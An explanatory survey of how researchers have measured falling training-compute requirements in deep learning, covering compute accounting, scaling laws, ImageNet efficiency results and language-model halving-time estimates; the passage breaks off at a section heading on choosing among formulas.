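# Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains in deep learning since 2020

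## What does it mean for an algorithm to save compute?

Deep learning uses examples to train neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, but the amount needed for a given result has fallen year after year as researchers found better network designs, training procedures and data. The best-known early measurement, OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that training an image classifier to the accuracy of a famous 2012 model took 44 times less computation by 2019. Later researchers studied language models and general ability, and their estimates of how fast the computation needed for fixed performance falls range from less than 2-fold to 60-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about facts and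 partly because they measure different things under the same name, so the definitions matter more here than usual.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run that produces a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. People who study algorithms count operations instead of dollars because the dollar cost also falls when chips or cloud rental get cheaper, or when the hardware is used better. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DawnBench, a public contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy fell only about 10-fold, over four years.

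A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what this costs. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so with N parameters and D training tokens the training compute is

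C ≈ 6ND

Multiplying a language model's parameters by its training tokens, then by six, gives an estimate of its training compute. For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the estimate is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second about 6,800 days. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations exactly for six models. Their counts ranged from 1% below to 10% above the formula's estimates. By convention, training compute covers only the final training run. It excludes failed runs, experiments, and the compute used for any other model whose outputs served as training data.

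### Loss and scaling laws

Researchers usually judge a language model by its loss, which measures its error in predicting text. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4. This means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

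Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3%. Researchers quote improvements in units of compute because even a slight drop in loss can require much more compute to achieve by scaling alone.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for this relationship. Most of the later work uses the form from Hoffmann and colleagues:

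L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to more than 400 training runs, but the fit went wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points back off a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

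L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to Chinchilla, Gopher and two hypothetical models. Gopher is an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters as Chinchilla and about a fifth of the data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
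| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Gopher's loss at 20 tokens per parameter | 46 billion | 0.91 trillion | 2.5 × 10²³ | 0.095 | 0.088 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla's loss at half the size | 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0.104 | 0.053 | 1.974 |

Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. These examples illustrate the arithmetic but can't replace measurements, because the constant 2085.43 alone has a standard error of 1,293. The formula also has a limited range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, treats such laws as local empirical fits, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann form's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it.

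### One gap, several names

Performance can be plotted against training compute on a graph where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Training one kind of model with more compute produces a rising curve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, depicts a better algorithm or better data as shifting the whole curve to the left.

The horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how many times less compute is now needed for the same performance. In the table, a model with 20 tokens per parameter matches Gopher's loss with half of Gopher's compute, so the better split between size and data reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at that loss.

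Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the same gap to put a price on single innovations. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the innovation, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same compute C and the innovation.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to do equally well.
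4. Divide C′ by C.

If an old method needs five times as much compute to match a new one, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 5. This measure lets researchers compare improvements reported on different scales, such as a few points on a mathematics exam and a small drop in perplexity. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a gain of 5 on one test does not make an innovation as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to improve performance across domains, while many innovations help in only one.

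Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date. A laboratory with four times last year's physical compute and methods three times as efficient has 12 times last year's effective compute.

A single multiplier can describe the gain only if the two curves are parallel. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) express the gain as a function of compute because the gain from some innovations grows with scale.

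### Converting between rates

Published estimates come as total factors, annual factors or halving times. A halving time is the time in which the required compute falls by half, and many sources call it the doubling time of efficiency. A total gain of F over T years is an annual factor of F^(1/T), so Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain over seven years is about 1.7-fold a year. A halving time of h months is an annual factor of 2^(12/h), so h = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual factor).

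| Annual factor | Halving time | Total gain after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 16 months | 4.8 |
| 2.5 | 9 months | 16 |
| 2.8 | 8 months | 23 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 27 |
| 4 | 6 months | 64 |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1,000 |
| 60 | 2 months | 216,000 |

Some authors give the rate in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* uses 0.4 orders of magnitude a year as its starting rate, which is the 2.5-fold row. Halving times in months can make estimates look closer than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. After three years, the 8-month rate gives a 23-fold gain and the 6-month rate a 64-fold gain.

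Annual factors calculated from short periods are especially suspect. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that fivefold reduction over twelve months gives an implausible gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

### Ways of measuring

The most direct approach is to retrain old and new models to the same target and compare the compute each one needs. Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To match it, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained later designs from scratch until each reached that accuracy, then calculated the training compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in one pass through the data,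 and the number of passes. This method doesn't rely on information that companies keep secret, and the operation counts are close to exact. But it requires working code for every design and a target that the oldest design can reach, so it can only measure progress on old abilities that take little compute to train. The results also depend on tuning, because developers usually tune a model for its final accuracy rather than for how quickly it reaches an early milestone.

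Retraining large language models would cost too much, so other researchers fit a line through models that companies have already released. They choose a level of ability, pick out the models that reached it with less training compute than any predecessor, and plot that compute against release date. The slope gives the rate at which the compute needed falls. Each model needs a release date, an estimate of its training compute, which developers often don't disclose, and a score that means the same thing in different years. Such scores are hard to get because benchmarks (standard tests) go from nearly impossible to trivial within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, address this by estimating an ability a for every model and a difficulty d for every benchmark, so that the expected score is σ(s(a − d)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1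 and s sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. Because different benchmarks share some of the same models, 1,324 scores are enough to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, including models with no benchmark in common. A single ability number hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that involves images. A larger problem is that the line often rests on only a few models, and its slope doesn't show why the compute fell. A model that needs less compute may have a better design or better data, or its developers may have copied from a stronger model or tuned it to the tests.

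Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a statistical model to published results for more than 200 language models. They started from the Hoffmann formula and replaced the parameter count N with N·e^(pt) and the token count D with D·e^(qt), where t is the number of years since a reference date and p and q are chosen to best fit the reported losses. Each parameter and token therefore counts for more as the years pass. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add, and the halving times combine as 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, the compute requirement would halve every 8. This approach uses data from ordinary models as well as record-holders, and it can estimate how an old method would have performed at a larger scale than anyone trained it. However,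 all its estimates depend on the assumed formula. It cannot reliably measure the gain from a single innovation or separate better data from better use of data, and it has difficulty separating the effects of algorithms and scale, since both improved together. It also assumes that all laboratories are equally advanced on any given date, which Epoch AI calls "clearly false".

Controlled ablations are the only one of these approaches that isolates causes. An ablation removes or reverts one component and measures how much worse the model performs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and recorded how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss on text outside its training data. They also tested components jointly and found a combined gain of 7.9-fold over an older design, the LSTM, whereas multiplying the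 separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. Adding up published claims would miss this difference. Ablations are expensive to run on large models, and these transformers had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters. Chinchilla is about 2,400 times larger than the biggest of them. Some innovations, such as better data selection, are also hard to remove cleanly, and for those Gundlach and colleagues had only other people's uncertain estimates.

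### Catching up and moving ahead

Retraining to a target and drawing lines both measure catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability after some model has first reached it. Frontier progress raises the best ability available, and it can be faster or slower than catch-up progress.

Hernandez and Brown argue that catch-up figures leave out the larger part of the compute savings. Their series begins with AlexNet, so it excludes AlexNet's own large improvement over earlier methods. They guess that scaling up DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, to match the Go program AlphaGo could have taken at least 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute. Nobody ran that experiment, and a series starting at AlphaGo would not include the saving.

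Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can reproduce an existing ability with much less compute, but the usual accounting ignores the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to exceed the abilities that run produced. The fastest published rates are catch-up rates, which measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, using a line through the models that needed the least compute. It would be a mistake to multiply a leading laboratory's compute by 60 on that basis.

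### Training a model and running it

All of these quantities concern training. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token, so the compute needed per token depends on the model's size and hardly at all on how long it trained. Chinchilla and Gopher used similar amounts of training compute, but Chinchilla needs a quarter as much compute to run.

Developers can also use more compute in training so that the model needs less to run. The last row of the first table describes a model half Chinchilla's size with the same predicted loss. It would take half as much compute to run and about 30% more to train, so it would look less efficient if only training compute were measured. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was most compute-efficient, but attributed this to limited hardware. Other savings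 do not appear on a graph of training compute at all. Multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that reduces the memory a running model needs, has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1 in training, meaning no saving, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Hernandez and Brown measured training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems would cost to run.

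## How much less compute do image classifiers need than in 2012?

The 44-fold fall in compute between AlexNet in 2012 and the most efficient network of 2019 comes from a sample of 16 image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown trained 15 of them from open-source code, mostly the example models that come with PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. EfficientNet-b0's developers supplied the figures for the other. Nearly all the networks used the same training recipe, with little tuning. Each was measured by how many epochs, or passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, it took to match AlexNet.

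AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations to classify one photograph and three times as many to train on it, including the backward pass. Training for 90 epochs takes 2.66 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion operations per photograph and matched AlexNet in 4 epochs, for a total of 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The table lists the networks that set a record for the least compute, with dates from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of such records.

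| Network | Date | Epochs | Billion operations per image | Compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
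| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The networks saved compute in different ways. GoogLeNet uses more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it needed so many fewer epochs that training it took 4.3 times less compute. The ShuffleNets needed more epochs than GoogLeNet but made up for it by using very little compute per epoch. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half the compute for each.

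The table omits ten of the 16 networks because they never held the record. Two of them, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-50, needed more compute than AlexNet. No network in the sample lowered the record between September 2014 and April 2017, although accuracy improved during that time. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error rate in ImageNet's annual contest fell from 6.7% in 2014 to 3.57% in 2015.

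Hernandez and Brown reported that the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, though the end points alone give slightly over 15. OpenAI compared this with Moore's law, taken as a halving of the price of computation every two years, which would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same seven years. Multiplied together, the two savings imply that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy cost about 480 times less in 2019 than in 2012, with better algorithms contributing more of the reduction than cheaper hardware.

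### Which ideas brought the savings

Hernandez and Brown name five ideas as causes of the drop in compute. They ran only a few ablations, so their list relies partly on what each network's developers credited.

Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections inside a network. GoogLeNet's designers described it as their main inspiration, so it may account for the 4.3-fold gain in that row of the table. If sparsity contributed as much to ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain, a factor of 5.8 remains for batch normalisation, which rescales the signals within a network during training, and residual connections, which let signals skip over layers. Batch normalisation's inventors reported that it cut the operations needed to match an earlier classifier 14-fold. Hernandez and Brown's team could not get a ShuffleNet to learn at all after removing it.

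Appropriate scaling means choosing a network size that suits the target. ResNet-50 is larger than it needs to be to match AlexNet's accuracy, and shrinking it made it 2.1 times more efficient at reaching that accuracy. EfficientNet was designed using architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs, and was 1.8 times more efficient than ShuffleNet. The table excludes the compute spent on the search.

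Multiplying the separate figures (4.3, 14, 2.1 and 1.8) gives more than 200, far above the measured total of 44. The 14-fold figure refers to a different target, and the gains from the ideas probably overlap, so the breakdown is best read as a list of likely contributors.

### How much the choices matter

The total is still sensitive to seemingly minor choices, such as the accuracy target. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 epochs and took another 28 to gain the last 0.3 percentage points. Hernandez and Brown calculate that with a target of 78.8%, the overall gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

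The learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the network makes at each step, matters more. Under the standard recipe it drops tenfold after every 30 epochs, and accuracy jumps right after each drop, so many networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31. Lowering the rate gradually instead often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy. That is one or two halvings of compute, compared with about five and a half for the whole 44-fold gain. AlexNet kept its original schedule, though it probably had less to gain from a gradual decline, because its target was its own final accuracy.

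The gain measured for EfficientNet-b0, the last model in the series, depends on counting its training in whole epochs. With 5 epochs instead of 4, the gain would be about 36-fold, and with 3 it would be 59-fold. For this comparison, its developers also shortened the initial period of low learning rates from five epochs to one. The target came from a re-implementation of AlexNet that scored below the 83.0% reported in the original 2012 paper, although the two may have cropped the test photographs differently.

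As a check, Hernandez and Brown repeated the comparison at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network that gets 92.9% of photographs right within five guesses. They reported a 10-fold fall in four years and a halving time of 17 months, and were surprised at how close this was to 16. The agreement is weaker than it looks. A 10-fold fall in four years corresponds to a halving time of about 14 months, and OpenAI's public list gives the compute figures as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, a 23-fold fall, next to the same factor of 10. (A teraflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.)

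Hernandez and Brown found that compute requirements fell faster for other tasks, including 61-fold in three years for machine translation. In the board game Go, AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero about a year later with an eighth of the compute. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained OpenAI Five from scratch and reached the same skill two months later with a fifth of the compute, a halving time of 25 days. But part of the original system's compute went to adapting to rule changes, which the game's publisher made about every two weeks during ten months of training. The Go and Dota 2 results each came mostly from one group working over a short period, and Hernandez and Brown warned against comparing those rates with the rates for image recognition and translation, which came from a large research community.

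### Why the authors thought 44 was too low

Hernandez and Brown think the largest omission is the saving from AlexNet itself, and they argue this from an extreme case. If you go back far enough, the alternative to a clever algorithm is brute-force search, which would take an astronomical amount of compute for many problems. Most of the total saving on such a problem therefore came before anyone could solve it. The argument shows that a large part of progress can come before the first measurement, but it doesn't quantify AlexNet's saving, and they concede that an astronomical ratio may not mean much.

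They also listed smaller reasons for thinking 44 an underestimate:

- Only AlexNet had heavy tuning for AlexNet-level accuracy.
- The re-implemented AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original, so the old method looked stronger than it was.
- The count ignores savings from arithmetic with fewer digits and from better use of the chips.

The estimate could also overstate progress. Image classification had attracted heavy investment and was widely agreed to have made great progress, so it may have improved faster than other tasks. The count also omits the compute used for architecture search, which may have been large even for designs that need little compute to train.

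Hernandez and Brown then combined their result with an earlier OpenAI analysis, which had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. For algorithmic gains, they used ShuffleNet v2's factor of 25, because EfficientNet came out only in 2019. Multiplying the two figures gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They defined effective compute as what a laboratory would have needed to match the leading systems of 2018 by scaling up 2012 models, with more parameters, more data and some tuning but no new ideas. They estimated that this would have taken 25 times as much compute as the 2018 systems actually used.

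"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" calls its estimate of a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute more speculative than the rest of its work. Nobody could test the estimate by experiment, and it applies a 25-fold efficiency gain measured on small image classifiers to the largest game-playing and language systems of the time. The paper says 25 is probably too low for those systems, because the compute needed fell faster in translation and games. Even so, physical compute accounts for most of the rise, and algorithms for about a fifth, measured in orders of magnitude.

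### The result depends on the target

AlexNet's accuracy is a very easy target by later standards. In the 2020 comparison, a network could have an error rate of 20.9% and still match AlexNet. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the choice of target largely determines the measured rate. An old design can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, so newer designs look only moderately better. The old design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, or might never reach it, in which case the measured gain has no upper limit.

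Some networks in the 2020 data would rank differently if the target were 90% accuracy instead of AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to match it, so it counts as a step backwards at that target, but its final accuracy was 86.8%, which AlexNet never reached. ResNet-50 needed almost twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to match AlexNet, but its final accuracy was 92.8%, compared with GoogLeNet's 88.0%.

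Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how the halving time changes with the target top-1 accuracy, which is the share of images for which the network's first guess is correct. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time in months |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The rates differ by more than a factor of ten, but almost all of the difference comes from accuracy targets near the best anyone had achieved. Raising the accuracy target from 60% to 80% shortens the compute halving time by only a month.

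### Fitting one formula to many networks

To avoid choosing a single target, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a scaling law with time terms to more than 100 published ImageNet classifiers. They estimated each network's training compute from its design and number of epochs, or from the time it spent on its chips. They left out re-implementations, whose results they considered unreliable, and designs from architecture search, which rules out EfficientNet. In their formula, accuracy is the product of a compute factor and a data factor:

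accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

σ is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's. For AlexNet, the year term and both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%.

Because the two factors multiply, a shortage of either one limits accuracy. With 2012 methods and AlexNet's training images, the data factor stays at 0.856, so even unlimited compute could not raise accuracy above 86%. A ceiling like this can make the halving time for an 88% target absurdly short.

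The pace of progress follows from the line for C. A year of better algorithms adds 0.159, and a doubling of compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. One year is therefore worth about one and a half doublings, which gives a halving time of about 8 months. The published figure is slightly longer, at 8.95 months, because it is an average over many refits of the formula to resampled data. It corresponds to an annual factor of 2.5. (Erdil and Besiroglu also state the growth of effective compute as 100.96% a year, which looks like a doubling. It is a rate in natural logarithms and means a factor of 2.7.)

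The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months, equivalent to annual factors of 10 and 1.4. The data could not narrow this range because most of the networks dated from the later years and quite different sets of coefficients fitted the results almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu added a penalty to keep the coefficients for data small, because without it they became unrealistic in about 5% of the refits. They also assumed a constant pace of progress, and they warn against concluding that the pace really was constant.

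### Algorithms, compute and data

The same formula can divide the improvement in accuracy among its causes, but the shares depend on the order in which the inputs change. For a hypothetical 2015 network trained on AlexNet's images with 30 times AlexNet's compute, the formula predicts 75.0% accuracy, up from 60.7% for AlexNet. If the algorithms improve first, they add 8.1 percentage points and the extra compute then adds 6.2. If the compute increases first, it adds 8.2 points and the better algorithms then add 6.1. The second change adds less because there is less error left to remove.

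Shapley values, a method from game theory, resolve this by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. In the example, algorithms get 7.1 points and compute gets 7.2. Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to pairs of well-known networks with three inputs, which can be ordered in six ways.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change |
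| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

The two ViT networks are Vision Transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. Epoch AI, where both authors worked, summarised the overall split as roughly 45% algorithms, 45% compute and 10% data. The share due to algorithms fell over time. Algorithms account for most of the improvement from AlexNet to the networks that trained on the same images, but for a third or less of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to its successors. These are shares of the accuracy that the formula predicts, so the formula's uncertainty applies to them too.

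Erdil and Besiroglu further divided the contribution of algorithms into progress that reduces the compute needed and progress that reduces the data needed. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, compute-saving progress explains 59.7% of the total improvement and data-saving progress 5.2%. Across all the pairs of models they compared, the compute-saving part was 4 to 11 times larger. The yearly gain in data efficiency was too small to distinguish from zero.

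This is consistent with the 2020 table, in which the largest single gain came from needing 22 times fewer epochs. Hernandez and Brown called that gain "data efficiency", but in the later work "data" means the number of different images in the training set. Extra epochs only repeat the same 1.28 million photographs, so needing fewer of them counts as a saving of compute. The later work found that researchers learned to train networks with much less compute on a given set of images, but it found little sign that they learned to manage with a smaller set. The evidence on the second point is weak because many of the networks were trained on the same images and because the penalty on the coefficients pulled the data terms towards zero.

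### Can 16 months and 9 months both be right?

The two halving times measure different things. The 16-month figure describes how quickly the fewest operations needed to reach one modest level of accuracy fell. The 9-month figure describes how quickly a unit of compute became more effective across about a hundred networks, each at the scale and accuracy its developers had chosen. If newer designs have a larger advantage at higher accuracy, the second rate should be faster.

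Erdil and Besiroglu gave the low target as one reason for the difference. Their table suggests that it explains little, since a target of 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, still gives 7.7 months. They also pointed to improved software libraries, which speed up old networks when someone re-implements them. But the comparison counts operations, not hours, and a faster library doesn't change the number of operations.

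Differences in the samples probably matter more. The 2020 series gave AlexNet a better starting point and ended with a network that the 2022 sample excluded. The 2022 work took each result as published, including any tuning by its developers. It also captured improvements that help only at larger scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who updated a 1989 digit-recognition network with modern techniques. Without extra data or compute, he cut its errors by more than half, but a miniature Vision Transformer with the same compute performed poorly. A comparison at small scale would therefore miss much of the Vision Transformer's value.

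The disagreement may also be due to chance. As Epoch AI acknowledges, 16 months lies well inside the interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months, so the later estimate does not refute the earlier one.

### Newer results on images

Neither estimate covers recent networks. The 2020 series ends with a network from May 2019, and the 2022 sample ends with the Vision Transformers of that period. OpenAI had promised to keep tracking efficiency records in public, but when a software catalogue last copied its list, in January 2025, the list had not changed since 1 June 2020. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still took its growth rate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, from the 2022 work.

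The closest thing to an update concerns CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes that people use for training-speed contests. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained a network to 94% accuracy with 3.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The best method of 2011 used 26 times more compute and reached only 80.5%. Because Jordan's network was also more accurate, the compute needed to reach 80.5% has fallen by at least a factor of 26. The actual reduction could be far larger, but nobody has measured it.

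Progress toward the target of 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 has been slower in recent years. Jordan puts the leading individual entry of 2019 at about 10.4 seconds on an Nvidia A100, and his own method takes 3.83 seconds without a final optimization that only makes better use of the hardware. Training time therefore fell 2.7-fold in about five years, halving roughly every three and a half years. Hernandez and Brown had suggested that if efficiency doubled only every five years, it would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. But this target is old, involves very small networks and gets less attention from researchers than it once did, so it is weak evidence about image recognition in general.

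Jordan's results also show that the compute needed rises steeply with the target accuracy. Going from 94% to 95% multiplied it by about four, and going from 95% to 96% multiplied it by about another five. In his ablations, one change to the network's initial parameters saved 3 epochs when added to a 21-epoch recipe, and removing it from the finished 9.9-epoch recipe added 2.9 epochs. The saving was a much larger fraction of training in the faster recipe. All but one of his changes saved a roughly fixed number of epochs in this way, so a multiplier measured in one recipe would not carry over to another.

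AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, fixes the network, the data and the hardware, and lets entrants change only the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that the winner trained about 28% faster than a well-tuned baseline, on average across eight tasks. For a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, the winner needed 43% of the allotted time and the baseline needed 91%. Only one entry, which was not the winner, reliably reached the target for ResNet-50. These results compare the running times of methods available at the same date, so they do not give an annual rate. They do suggest that a better training procedure alone brings much smaller gains than the 44-fold total.

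*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the next round, which required each entry to use one fixed set of training settings for nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW had won earlier under similar rules, and an updated version of it came first. The runner-up was in effect a carefully tuned AdamW, a standard method from the 2010s. Here too the target affected the ranking. When the organisers made every target 12% easier, a newer method called Muon rose from sixth place to first.

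## How fast did the compute needed for language modelling fall from 2012 to 2023?

The compute needed to reach a given language-modelling performance halved about every eight months, according to the main estimate for this period. Ho and colleagues made the estimate in 2024 by fitting one scaling law with time terms to many published results, a method Erdil and Besiroglu had used on image classifiers. Their first central figure was a halving time of 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They have since widened the interval considerably, and a later critic argued that the method could be wrong by more than the interval allows.

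### The models and the tests

Few tests have been used on language models from both 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues chose three that researchers had used for years: Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text, and WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, which are Wikipedia articles. The two WikiText sets share the same test text, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set. Researchers report results on all three as perplexity.

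Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. Only about 231 had all the data the formula needs: perplexity per token, publication date, parameter count and training set size. The sample starts with recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, and includes 103 transformers. It spans more than eight orders of magnitude of training compute. They left out distilled and pruned models, models that look up text while running, and designs from architecture search, because they expected these to scale differently. They also used at most three models from each paper, so that a few papers with many results would not dominate.

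### From losses to a halving time

The formula treats better methods as if they enlarged the model and its training data:

L = A/(N·e^(pt))^α + B/(D·e^(qt))^β

In this formula, t is the number of years from a reference date, and the terms in brackets are the effective parameters and effective data. The formula omits the constant E, the loss of a perfect predictor, because the sample was too noisy to estimate it. Adding E back changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.8 months.

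Fitting the formula gives the exponents α and β, which measure how much scale helps, and the products αp and βq, which measure how much each term shrinks in a year at fixed scale. The published values lead to a halving time in three steps:

1. For data, β is 0.040 and βq is 0.036, so q is 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year. Effective data doubles after ln 2/0.90 years, which is 9.24 months.
2. For parameters, α is 0.068 and αp is 0.004, so p is about 0.059 a year. Effective parameters double after 11.8 years, or 141 months.
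3. The two growth rates add up, so the halving time is T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^-1 = (1/141 + 1/9.24)^-1, or 8.7 months.

The published 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of 100 refits to resampled data.

In this example, almost all of the progress comes from using data better, but the sample can't support that conclusion. Neither yearly term is distinguishable from zero on its own, and in the refits one tends to rise when the other falls. Their sum is much steadier and was positive in 95% of 1,000 refits. Epoch AI later reported that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters, while the overall rate stayed more stable.

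The rate is the improvement from a year of progress divided by the improvement from extra scale. If the fit underestimates how much scale helps, it overestimates how much compute a year of progress is equivalent to.

### Choosing among 90 formulas

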